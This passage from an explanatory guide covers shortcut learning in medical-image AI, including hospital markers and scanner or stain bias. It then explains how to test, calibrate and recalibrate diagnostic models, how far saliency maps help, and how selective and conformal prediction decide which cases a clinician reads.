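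The researchers built a second dataset from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports AUCs above 0.99 when the networks were tested on new images from their training sources, but 0.70 and 0.76 on the dataset they weren't trained on. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so the networks lost about half of their predictive ability. Nine other network designs had the same problem. In the Spanish data, the negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, at different times, although the data had looked safer because all the images came from one region.

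These networks probably did little harm. In an Allen School (2021) news article, DeGrave says that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", since hospitals mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Newer models still encode the laboratory

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, and adapt it to a specific task. Researchers have checked several of these models for shortcuts in pathology, where the images are scans of stained tissue. Laboratories differ in how they stain tissue and which scanners they use, and both differences leave traces in the image.

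*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten publicly available models and found that all of them strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from. The centre was easier to predict than the cancer type from a model's internal representation of an image. When classifiers built on the models got the cancer type wrong, it was specifically because they confused the image with images of other cancers from the same centre.

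*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes a benchmark for this problem, PathoROB, which covers 28 biological classes (such as tissue and cancer types) from 34 medical centres. For each image, the benchmark finds the other images that the model represents most similarly. It counts those of the same class from a different centre (SO) and those of a different class from the same centre (OS), and computes

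robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

An index of 1 means that biology always outweighs the centre in these comparisons, and 0.5 means that they have equal influence. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports values from 0.470 to 0.861 for seven foundation models. For the lowest-scoring model, similar images were slightly more likely to share only the centre than only the class.

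The same paper describes a partial remedy. The researchers trained the models to match images of the same spot of tissue across ten stains and five scanners. The index rose to between 0.836 and 0.909, although several models became less well calibrated.

Scanner differences can also change a model's output for the same tissue. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) found that foundation models still have this scanner bias. The fine-tuning paper cites a controlled study of identical slides in which the AUC stayed almost the same across scanners but the calibration shifted. A new scanner could therefore move some patients across a treatment threshold without any change in their disease.

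These results may not apply to foundation models for X-rays. Even in pathology, a model can encode which scanner produced an image without using that information for a particular diagnosis, so a low index is a reason to test the finished diagnostic system.

### Testing for a shortcut

Checking for data leakage first makes sense because it can spoil the results of every other test. The NIH collection contains nearly four X-rays per patient. If a developer divides the images at random, the same person can appear in both the training and the test set, and the network may recognise the person instead of the disease. The developer should therefore keep all of a patient's images together, then search for duplicates, especially if the dataset combines public collections that share images. If the training and test sets overlap, the reported accuracy can't be trusted. The same is true for models that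 predict how drugs bind to proteins. Even with a clean split, a network can still use shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues kept each patient's images together, but their networks still relied on markers and positioning.

Developers can also examine the dataset before training a diagnostic model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software that summarises large image collections and selects images for people to review. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks designed to detect specific image properties. If a network that detects sharpness can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, sharpness is a possible shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This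 kind of test can only find shortcuts that someone has thought to check for.

The next step is to calculate the AUC separately for each hospital and patient group, which needs no new data. If the pooled AUC is much higher than the separate ones, differences between the groups are contributing to it. In Zech and colleagues' study, a network trained only on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 at the NIH, and one trained only on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.802 at Mount Sinai. A network trained on images from both hospitals had a pooled AUC of 0.931, but its AUC was only 0.733 at the NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai, so training on both did not meaningfully improve diagnosis at either hospital.

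Scoring a model separately at each hospital doesn't reveal shortcuts within a hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. To find these shortcuts, a hospital also has to score the model separately by department, machine and patient group, and the smallest groups may have too few cases for a reliable result.

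Someone who suspects that a model relies on a particular feature can mask or alter it and see whether the model's score changes. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left–right markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive images, multiplied the predicted odds by about 700.

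DeGrave describes a similar test on real skin. Researchers compared the outputs of an approved skin-cancer system before and after they marked the skin with surgical ink, and found that the system relied partly on the ink.

Altering a feature can show directly that the model responds to it, which a correlation can't do. But if the output doesn't change, that rules out only the feature tested. In Zech and colleagues' study, the hospital would still have been identifiable with the metal marker hidden. They divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, and on average 36 of these were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. An edited image may also look unlike anything in the training data, so a changed score could partly reflect the editing. The COVID-19 experiment used random patches to control for this. For language models that answer questions about scans, testers can remove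 the image altogether.

Matching can control for several suspected features at once. The tester pairs each ill patient with a healthy one of the same sex and similar age, from the same hospital, and X-rayed on the same type of machine. In the two-hospital example, this would give 300 pairs at A and 20 at B, and the rule's AUC would drop to 0.5. Zech and colleagues' balanced dataset was similar, with the same pneumonia rate at both hospitals and in both sexes, but it did not pair individual patients. If a model still performs well on matched patients, the matched features can't explain its performance, but other features could, including any that nobody recorded.

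Positive and negative images can't be matched by source if all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from another. For the asthma problem, the useful comparison would be with asthma patients who did not receive intensive care, but the hospitals had sent most asthma patients to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to collect better data.

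The most demanding test is external validation, because it requires labelled cases from another hospital. Good results show that the pattern works in at least one other hospital, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it may still not be a medical one. Networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets, and differences in patient positioning also carried over from one dataset to the other. A model that used these features could keep some of its accuracy in a new hospital without detecting COVID-19. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

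Poor external results don't prove that the model uses a shortcut either, since the new hospital may have different patients or label its images differently. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test counting only images where a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, and the performance gap remained.

Differences in labelling can also make a model look better at a new hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. One network's average AUC fell from 0.857 on NIH images to 0.824 at Stanford, but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, where the comparison covered a slightly different set of findings. The researchers think the rise may reflect better labels, because five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software extracted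 the NIH labels from written reports. The thresholds transferred far less well than the AUC. At the threshold chosen on NIH images, the same network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs dropped from 42% to under 1% at Stanford.

### What heat maps can and can't reveal

A saliency map is a heat map that highlights the parts of an image that most influence the model's score. Developers often offer these maps as a safeguard, assuming that a doctor will notice if the model relies on the wrong part of the image.

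These maps can help researchers find shortcuts. In DeGrave and colleagues' study, the maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted markers, arrows, image corners and the diaphragm. These results suggested which features to swap in the experiments. The researchers had to examine many images. Janizek, a co-author, says in the Allen School article that a model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that problems become clear only over many. According to DeGrave's thesis, groups that developed COVID-19 models had published only one to three maps each.

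A map shows where in the image the evidence is, but not what it is. If the lungs are highlighted, the model may be responding to pneumonia or to the sharpness of the image. A tissue stain affects the whole slide, so there may be no suspicious spot to highlight. To get around these limits, DeGrave and colleagues also trained image-generating networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, as well as the markers and the image borders.

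A doctor treating a patient needs to know whether the model's answer for that patient is wrong, and heat maps are poor at showing this. Chapagai and colleagues examined 303,768 decisions by each of their two networks. On 520 findings at Stanford, the hottest point of the map fell inside the area marked by radiologists 57.5% of the time for the better network and 38.1% for the other. When other radiologists were asked to mark the most representative point, it fell inside that area 88.8% of the time.

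The researchers then measured how strongly each map focused on the chest. For the better network, correct and incorrect positive findings had almost the same focus. The AUC, which measures how well this focus separated correct findings from incorrect ones, was 0.484 at the NIH, no better than guessing. The AUC for the model's own confidence, measured as the distance of its score from the threshold, was 0.646. Adding the map to an error detector based on confidence never raised the AUC by more than 0.011.

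In Hanoi, adding the map made the detector worse for one network. Maps focused on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi, so the rule learned at the NIH was backwards there. About 57% of that network's positive findings in Hanoi were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most chest-focused maps reduced it only to 50%.

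The mathematics of this type of network helps explain the result. The sum of the map's values over the whole image is proportional to the score, apart from a constant. The map therefore shows how the evidence behind the score is distributed across the image, but adds no independent measurement. A confident false positive comes from strong but misleading evidence, which is usually in the chest, like the evidence for a true positive.

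The study reduced each map to a single number and didn't test how radiologists use the maps. A radiologist might notice a suspicious detail that the number doesn't reflect. But a sensible-looking map is not a good reason to trust a particular finding.

### Can a shortcut be harmless?

Some shortcuts are real associations, which arguably do no harm while they remain stable. DeGrave gives the example of a model that infers a higher risk of COVID-19 because the patient looks old. He says in the Allen School article that this is "not wrong per se", but doctors would not expect it from an X-ray reading and couldn't see that it had happened. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, similarly says that the pneumonia model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to predict outcomes under usual care, and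 asthma patients usually receive intensive care.

The argument is weaker for diagnosis. In the two-hospital example, the rule would be useless for deciding which patients at hospital A are ill, even if the association stayed stable for years. A doctor there already knows that 30% of patients have the disease, so if she treats a score of 0.30 as extra evidence from the X-ray, she counts the same fact twice.

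Stability can also end suddenly. If the rule recognises hospital A by its X-ray machines, and A replaces them with the type used at B, every patient at A gets a score of 0.02, so all 300 ill patients get a confident negative. The disease and the patients have not changed, and a validation study from the previous year would not have predicted this failure.

Other shortcuts are harmful even though they are stable. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and Zech and colleagues note that these drains often appear in the NIH X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung. A model that detects drains could work in every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. In the asthma case, acting on the prediction would destroy the association, because asthma patients sent home as low-risk would lose the care that had made their risk low.

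Some evidence also suggests that models can do without shortcuts with little loss of accuracy. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports that reducing the influence of stains and scanners changed accuracy, averaged over three datasets, by no more than half a percentage point in any of the seven models. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia model trained so that its output didn't depend on whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from the front or the back. This model did better at outside hospitals than one trained in the usual way.

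## Measuring and repairing the confidence figure

Once a hospital is reasonably sure that a model responds to signs of the disease, it can check whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten patients who score 0.9 have the disease. If they aren't, a simple formula can often correct them, but it can't show which high scores are wrong.

### Comparing scores with outcomes

The test needs patients with a confirmed diagnosis who played no part in fitting the model. The tester groups them by score and compares each group's average score with the share who had the disease. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients:

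| Score | Patients | Had the disease | Observed share | Gap | Gap × share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 48 | 8% | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 90 | 36% | 0.14 | 0.035 |
| 0.9 | 150 | 105 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| All | 1,000 | 243 | 24.3% | | 0.077 |

In this clinic, seven in ten patients who score 0.9 are ill. With 150 patients in the group, chance could explain a gap of several percentage points between the score and the actual rate, but not a gap of twenty. If only ten patients had scored 0.9 and seven of them were ill, the result would prove little, because even with a perfectly calibrated model, seven or fewer of the ten would be ill about 7% of the time.

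A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, graphs the same comparison, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. All three points in the example lie below it, so the scores are too high. Van Calster and colleagues consider this plot, with confidence intervals, the key tool for assessing calibration. It shows when a model overestimates risk in one range and underestimates it in another, which a summary figure can hide.

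The low scorers need a confirmed diagnosis too, which the Ugandan tuberculosis programme's routine data don't include.

### Summary figures and what they hide

The simplest summary compares the total of the scores in the table, 320 expected cases, with the 243 patients who actually had the disease. The calibration intercept expresses this error in log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the score. It is the constant that, when added to every patient's log odds, makes the two totals match. An intercept of 0 means the scores are right on average, and a negative one, such as the −0.64 here, means they are too high. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the intercept was 0.81, so a woman with a predicted risk of 10% had a real risk of roughly 20%.

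The calibration slope measures whether the scores are too spread out. The tester fits the equation

log odds of disease = a + b × log odds of the score

and b is the slope. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, with high scores too high and low scores too low. A slope above 1 means they are too close to the average. The example has a slope of 0.76. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, with a confidence interval that included 1, so its main fault was that its probabilities were too low overall.

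The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counted as 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. A patient with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total before averaging if ill and 0.81 if healthy. The example has a Brier score of 0.144. Replacing each score with the observed share would lower it only to 0.133, because most of it comes from ill and healthy patients having the same score. *Probability calibration*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library scikit-learn, warns that a model with a lower Brier score may be worse calibrated but better at separating the two groups. The Brier score also depends on how common the disease is. If 1% of patients are ill, giving everyone a score of 0.01 produces a seemingly excellent Brier score of about 0.01 without separating ill patients from healthy ones.

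Machine-learning papers most often report the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (patients in group ÷ all patients) × |average score in group − observed share in group|

This is the sum of the table's last column, 0.077. It is an average over patients, so the 600 low scorers pull it down, and it largely obscures the gap of 0.20 among the patients with the highest scores.

The ECE also depends on how the tester groups the scores. Suppose 100 patients score 0.82 and 97 of them are ill, while another 100 score 0.92 and 77 are ill. With groups 0.1 wide, each set of patients has a gap of 0.15, so the ECE is 0.15. With groups 0.2 wide, all 200 patients fall into one group. Their average score is 0.87 and 87% of them are ill, so the ECE is zero.

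The definition of ECE also varies. Guo and colleagues compare the model's confidence in its chosen answer with how often that answer is right, so a score of 0.1 counts as 0.9 confidence in "no disease". In the example, this puts the 600 low scorers (92% right) in the same group as the 150 high scorers (70% right). Together they are right 87.6% of the time, and the ECE falls to 0.053 because the slight underconfidence in the negatives masks the severe overconfidence in the positives. A hospital that receives an ECE from a supplier should ask which definition and groups it uses, and preferably ask for the plot.

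### Four repairs

The usual repairs adjust the network's scores with a formula, fitted on patients who were not in the training data, without changing the network itself.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. In a yes-or-no model, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, a score of 0.75. A temperature below 1 makes the scores more extreme. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network that sorts photographs into a hundred categories.

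The method also worked on medical images in *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026), which applied it to three networks that classify cells from cervical smears. Their ECE fell from 0.073–0.085 to 0.004–0.013. The networks had been underconfident, so the fitted temperatures were below 1. The paper links this underconfidence to a training method that balanced the rare and common classes. Both results are for test images from the same source as the images used to fit the temperature.

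Platt scaling fits the equation for the calibration slope and uses the result as the new score, so it can correct both the overall level and the spread of the scores. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never goes down as the original score rises, so it can correct a distortion of any shape as long as higher scores still mean higher risk.

Correction for prevalence shifts all the log odds by the same amount. If the disease rate in the training data and the local rate are both known, the formula is

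new odds = old odds × (local odds of disease ÷ training odds of disease)

If half the training patients were ill (odds of 1) but only 10% of local patients are (odds of 1/9), the correction lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.5. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a model that predicts antibiotic resistance before laboratory results arrive, lets an outside hospital apply this correction by entering its own resistance rate. A hospital can instead estimate the shift from a small group of its own patients with known outcomes. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) chooses the shift that makes the group's average score equal its disease rate.

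The correction assumes that the hospitals differ only in how common the disease is, so the model receives the same kind of data from ill patients at both hospitals, and likewise from healthy patients. A new scanner can break this assumption. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) recommends the correction but says that testing on data from the new site is still essential.

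Applied to the 1,000 patients in the example, the repairs give these scores:

| Original score | Observed share | Temperature (T = 1.12) | Shift only | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| ECE | | 0.088 | 0.038 | 0.014 | 0 |

Temperature scaling does worst because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct scores that are too high overall. It makes the ECE in the table slightly worse than the original 0.077, but the ECE improves from 0.053 to 0.035 under Guo and colleagues' definition. The shift corrects the total but leaves the high scores too high.

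Isotonic regression has no error here only because it was fitted to these same patients, so a fair comparison needs new ones. *ARMD-Predict* acknowledges a similar problem. Its developers used the ECE on the test patients to choose between corrected and uncorrected scores, then reported that same ECE, so the published figure is probably too favourable.

### How much local data each repair needs

Prevalence correction needs the least data. If the hospital knows its disease rate from its records, it doesn't need any new patients with confirmed diagnoses. A rate estimated from a small group is less reliable. If 10 of 100 patients are ill, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 5% to 18%.

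The best evidence on Platt scaling and isotonic regression is an older paper, *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005). It tested both methods on eight datasets, two of them medical, using between 32 and 8,192 cases to fit the repair. Platt scaling did better up to a point somewhere between 200 and 1,000 cases, and isotonic regression was as good or better from 1,000 cases on. With less data, isotonic regression tends to fit the quirks of the sample. When there were few cases, both methods made small neural networks slightly worse, because those networks were already well calibrated. A hospital should therefore measure a model's calibration before trying to repair it.

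Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it should need fewer cases than Platt scaling, but there is no agreed minimum. More flexible methods can make calibration worse. Guo and colleagues also tried a method that recombines all the logits and has over ten thousand parameters when there are a hundred categories. It raised the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%.

Checking the repaired figure can take more patients than repairing it. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, cite rules of thumb of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it to estimate the slope, and 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. If 1% of patients have the disease, finding 200 cases means testing about 20,000 people. The researchers regard these rules as only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on how the scores are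 distributed.

They also simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model, with 100 patients in each. Among patients with a predicted risk of 0.9, the observed risk ranged from about 0.6 to 1 across the studies. A hospital with 100 patients could therefore reject a good model or accept a bad one. The liver cancer study *Preoperative MRI features and clinical factors for predicting early recurrence* included a test on 62 patients at a second hospital, where the confidence interval for the slope ran from 1.9 to 46.

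### What rescaling can't do

For a yes-or-no score, temperature scaling keeps all patients in the same order, so it can't separate a confident error from a confident correct answer. Suppose two patients both have a score of 0.97, but only one has the disease. Temperature scaling with T = 2 gives both a score of 0.85. If the healthy patient had started at 0.98, she would still have the higher score after scaling. Prevalence correction and Platt scaling with a positive slope also preserve the order. Isotonic regression can create ties but can't reverse the order. With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which of two patients has the more confident answer, but it never changes the answers.

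In the cervical smear results, the ECE fell by 85% to 95%, but accuracy and AUC stayed the same to four decimal places, so the networks made as many mistakes as before. A repair is still useful, because a doctor who knows that 0.9 means seven in ten is more likely to order another test. But she would order it for all 150 patients with that score in the example, and she still wouldn't know which 45 are healthy. Sending only some cases to a person requires a score that ranks likely errors above correct answers, which calibration does not provide.

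A model can also be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for a subgroup. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients who score 0.9, 900 have the disease, so the point on the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal. Of these patients, 800 come from the clinic's usual population, and 752 of them (94%) are ill. The other 200 belong to a smaller group, and only 148 of them (74%) are ill, so 26% of the positive answers in that group are wrong.

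The remedy is to draw a separate plot for each important group, as Van Calster and colleagues did for women before and after menopause. If the groups need different corrections, the hospital can fit one for each, but each group must have enough patients. Checking every possible combination of patient characteristics is impossible in practice. A calibrated model can also be useless, like the rule that identifies only the patient's hospital.

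### What happens at another hospital

In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether a repair made with one hospital's data still works at another. They trained two standard networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, to detect a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs, using 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. They fitted a separate temperature for each combination of network and finding on 202 other CheXpert images. Then they applied the networks and temperatures unchanged to about 1,800 images from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a different hospital system.

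| Network and finding | AUC, CheXpert → MIMIC-CXR | ECE on MIMIC-CXR, before → after scaling | Average confidence in wrong answers, before → after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, collapsed lung | 0.914 → 0.836 | 0.022 → 0.028 | 0.833 → 0.864 |
| ResNet, fluid | 0.932 → 0.855 | 0.181 → 0.181 | 0.721 → 0.764 |
| DenseNet, collapsed lung | 0.935 → 0.810 | 0.049 → 0.046 | 0.791 → 0.819 |
| DenseNet, fluid | 0.926 → 0.853 | 0.100 → 0.105 | 0.702 → 0.741 |

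The repair made almost no difference to the ECE at the new hospital. Calibration there was also hard to predict from the original results. Before any repair, ResNet's ECE for a collapsed lung was better on MIMIC-CXR than on CheXpert (0.022 against 0.080), while its ECE for fluid was worse (0.181 against 0.100). The researchers think the improvement was partly luck, because the higher rate of collapsed lungs in MIMIC-CXR offset the network's underconfidence.

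Confidence in wrong answers rose in all four cases, as Zhang and colleagues stress, because all four fitted temperatures were below 1. A temperature below 1 raises confidence in every answer, right or wrong, at any hospital, while one above 1 lowers it. The fitted temperatures are also uncertain, because only about seven of the 202 images (3.5%) showed a collapsed lung. The study gives good reason not to rely on a repair fitted elsewhere, but it doesn't show that temperature scaling generally raises confidence in wrong answers.

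DenseNet's highest scores for a collapsed lung are more worrying than its ECE of 0.049 suggests. The researchers counted 18 correct and 8 false positives among its scores of 0.9 or more, so only 69% of those answers were right. Some of the 8 may be labelling mistakes, since software assigned the labels. DenseNet's Brier score of 0.057 is also less impressive than it looks, because a collapsed lung appeared in only 5.9% of the images, and giving every image a score of 0.059 would have done about as well.

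Risk prediction models have the same problem. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* (2026) describes a model that predicts which patients will stay in hospital unusually long after aortic repair. At the original hospital, its calibration was almost perfect, with an intercept of 0.005 and a slope of 1.007. At a second hospital, the model still ranked patients well, and its slope of 0.859 was not clearly different from 1. But the intercept was 1.633, so a predicted risk of 20% corresponded to a real risk of more than 50%. The paper suggests that differences in care and discharge policies were a likely cause.

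A model can also overestimate risk. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* took a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy and tested it at a second hospital, where the condition was less common. The AUC hardly changed (0.708 and 0.718), but the intercept was −1.043, so the predicted risks were much too high.

### When to recalibrate and when to reject the model

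Recalibration is enough when the model ranks local patients well and its errors follow a simple pattern that is similar across the main patient groups. For example, *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* (2026) tested four diabetes risk models on African and European populations, and adjusting the intercept and slope corrected the systematic errors in every population. In a group of African migrants, the remaining average gap between predicted and observed risk was 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points for the three models with reported figures.

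Until a hospital has enough data to recalibrate a model, it may still be able to use the model to rank patients by risk. *Development and external validation of a parsimonious lactate-to-diastolic blood pressure ratio model* recommends using its own model of death from septic shock only for ranking until someone has recalibrated it locally.

Sometimes a new intercept and slope are not enough to correct the model. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, notes that simple updates are difficult when the effects of individual predictors differ between places. Developers might then have to estimate those effects again from local data. For a deep network, this means further training, which produces a new model, so the hospital has to repeat the earlier checks.

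Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a repair has worked. After Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its probabilities were closer to the observed risks, but its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell. More women passed the threshold, so the model found more of the cancers but also produced more false alarms. Accuracy gives both mistakes equal weight, but using a 10% threshold implies that missing a cancer is nine times worse than a false alarm.

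The researchers recommend net benefit instead, which weighs the two mistakes according to the threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ patients) − (false positives ÷ patients) × t/(1 − t)

Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.44 at the 10% threshold before recalibration, slightly better than the 0.43 from giving every woman the advanced operation.

In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose a treatment is worthwhile only if the risk is at least 80%. The uncorrected scores would lead doctors to treat the 150 patients who scored 0.9, of whom 105 are ill and 45 are not. The net benefit is 0.105 − 0.045 × 4, or −0.075, so using the model is worse than treating nobody. Recalibration prevents this harm by lowering those scores to about 0.7, but then no patient reaches the threshold and the model is useless for this decision. It could still help with a decision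 that has a lower threshold, such as whether to order another test.

A hospital should reject a model for a particular use if, even after recalibration, its net benefit is no higher than that of treating everyone or nobody. It should also reject a model that ranks local patients little better than chance or depends on a shortcut, since rescaling can't fix either fault. If the scores are badly calibrated for an important patient group that is too small for a separate correction, the hospital should at least not use them for that group.

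## Deciding which cases a person must read

In selective prediction, the software answers some cases and leaves the rest to a clinician. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) lists what such a system needs: a model, a measure of how uncertain each answer is, and a rule for deferral, or handing a case over. The uncertainty measure has to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, which calibration doesn't ensure.

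### Answering only some of the cases

The simplest rule is for the software to answer only when the model's confidence reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases the software answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

In the calibration example, isotonic regression corrected the scores of 1,000 patients to 0.08, 0.36 and 0.70. The model outputs "disease" if the corrected score is above 0.5. Its confidence is 0.92 for the 600 patients with a score of 0.08, 0.64 for the 250 with 0.36, and 0.70 for the 150 with 0.70.

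| Confidence required | Answered by the software | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Left to a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 48 | 8.0% | 400 |
| 0.7 | 750 | 93 | 12.4% | 250 |
| None | 1,000 | 183 | 18.3% | 0 |

A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Researchers often summarise it by the area under the curve (AURC), the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. A model can have a high AURC because it makes many mistakes or because its uncertainty measure ranks them badly. To measure only the ranking, *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) subtracts the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same answers would have. Merging results from several versions of a model can distort the curve. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026)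 notes that its versions had different temperatures, so the same confidence didn't mean the same thing in each.

The thyroid paper also reports generalized risk, which counts wrong answers as a share of all cases, including those the software didn't answer. In the table, this is 4.8%, 9.3% and 18.3%. This figure is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how many mistakes will go through without a clinician reading the case.

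Both kinds of risk count missed disease and false alarms together. All 48 wrong answers in the first row are ill patients whom the software called healthy, about a fifth of the 243 ill patients in the group. If 5% of people are ill, a program that calls everyone healthy has a selective risk of 5% at full coverage but finds no cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of screening for retinal disease, reports that in screening for glaucoma, the software could answer 58.9% of cases with a selective risk of 5%. A clinic would also need to know how many of the errors were missed glaucoma, and whether it has enough staff to read the other 41.1% of cases.

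### Looking for signs of uncertainty

A single network's confidence is a crude measure, but *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) cites benchmarks in which more elaborate methods did not consistently do better. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) examined a network that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. The network was overconfident, but its confidence still separated correct from incorrect parts of the outline with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88.

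One alternative is a deep ensemble, in which developers train several copies of a network on the same data with different random starting values and treat disagreement between the copies as a sign of uncertainty. This could help with a patient unlike any in the training data, for whom ten equally good networks might give scores from 0.2 to 0.99. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) warns that many papers use "deep ensemble" for networks trained on different parts of the data. Those networks may disagree only because some had no examples of a rare condition.

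An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for training, and the gain is sometimes small. In the brain tumour study, three networks together had an expected calibration error of 0.059 to 0.065, compared with 0.069 to 0.075 for a single network. The ensemble drew the boundary of one tumour region more accurately and that of another less accurately.

Test-time augmentation needs only one network. The software makes several altered copies of the input, for example by rotating the image slightly, and runs the network on each. If a small rotation changes the answer, a clinician should look at the case.

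Other methods, called out-of-distribution detection, test whether the input is unfamiliar. The software compares the network's internal representation of a new image with those of the training images and flags the image if it is too far from them. This should easily catch a knee X-ray sent to a model trained on chest X-rays. But Shu and colleagues point out that these methods have trouble detecting subtle errors on images that resemble the training data.

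In the invented clinic with two retinal cameras, a perfect detector of photographs from the new camera would send 20 photographs to a doctor and prevent 5 of the 32 confident errors. It would not flag the other 27, because they were on photographs from the usual camera.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the true one at a chosen average rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) shows how to add it to any trained model. Suppose a hospital will accept a 10% error rate and has 99 calibration cases, which are patients with confirmed diagnoses whose data was not used in training.

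1. For each calibration case, take the model's score for the true diagnosis and subtract it from 1. The result is the nonconformity score. If the model gave the true diagnosis 0.95, this is 0.05, and if the model gave it only 0.2, this is 0.8.
2. Sort the 99 nonconformity scores from smallest to largest. The position of the cut-off is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest. With other numbers of cases, round the position up.
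3. For a new patient, subtract the model's score for each possible diagnosis from 1. Keep every diagnosis for which the result is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the 90th smallest nonconformity score is 0.65, so a diagnosis stays in the set if the model's score for it is at least 0.35. An X-ray with scores of 0.55 for tuberculosis, 0.40 for pneumonia and 0.05 for normal gets the set "tuberculosis or pneumonia". An X-ray with scores of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 gets "tuberculosis" alone.

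The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, their nonconformity score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are sorted. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in exactly those cases the set contains the true diagnosis. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces larger sets, which are less useful.

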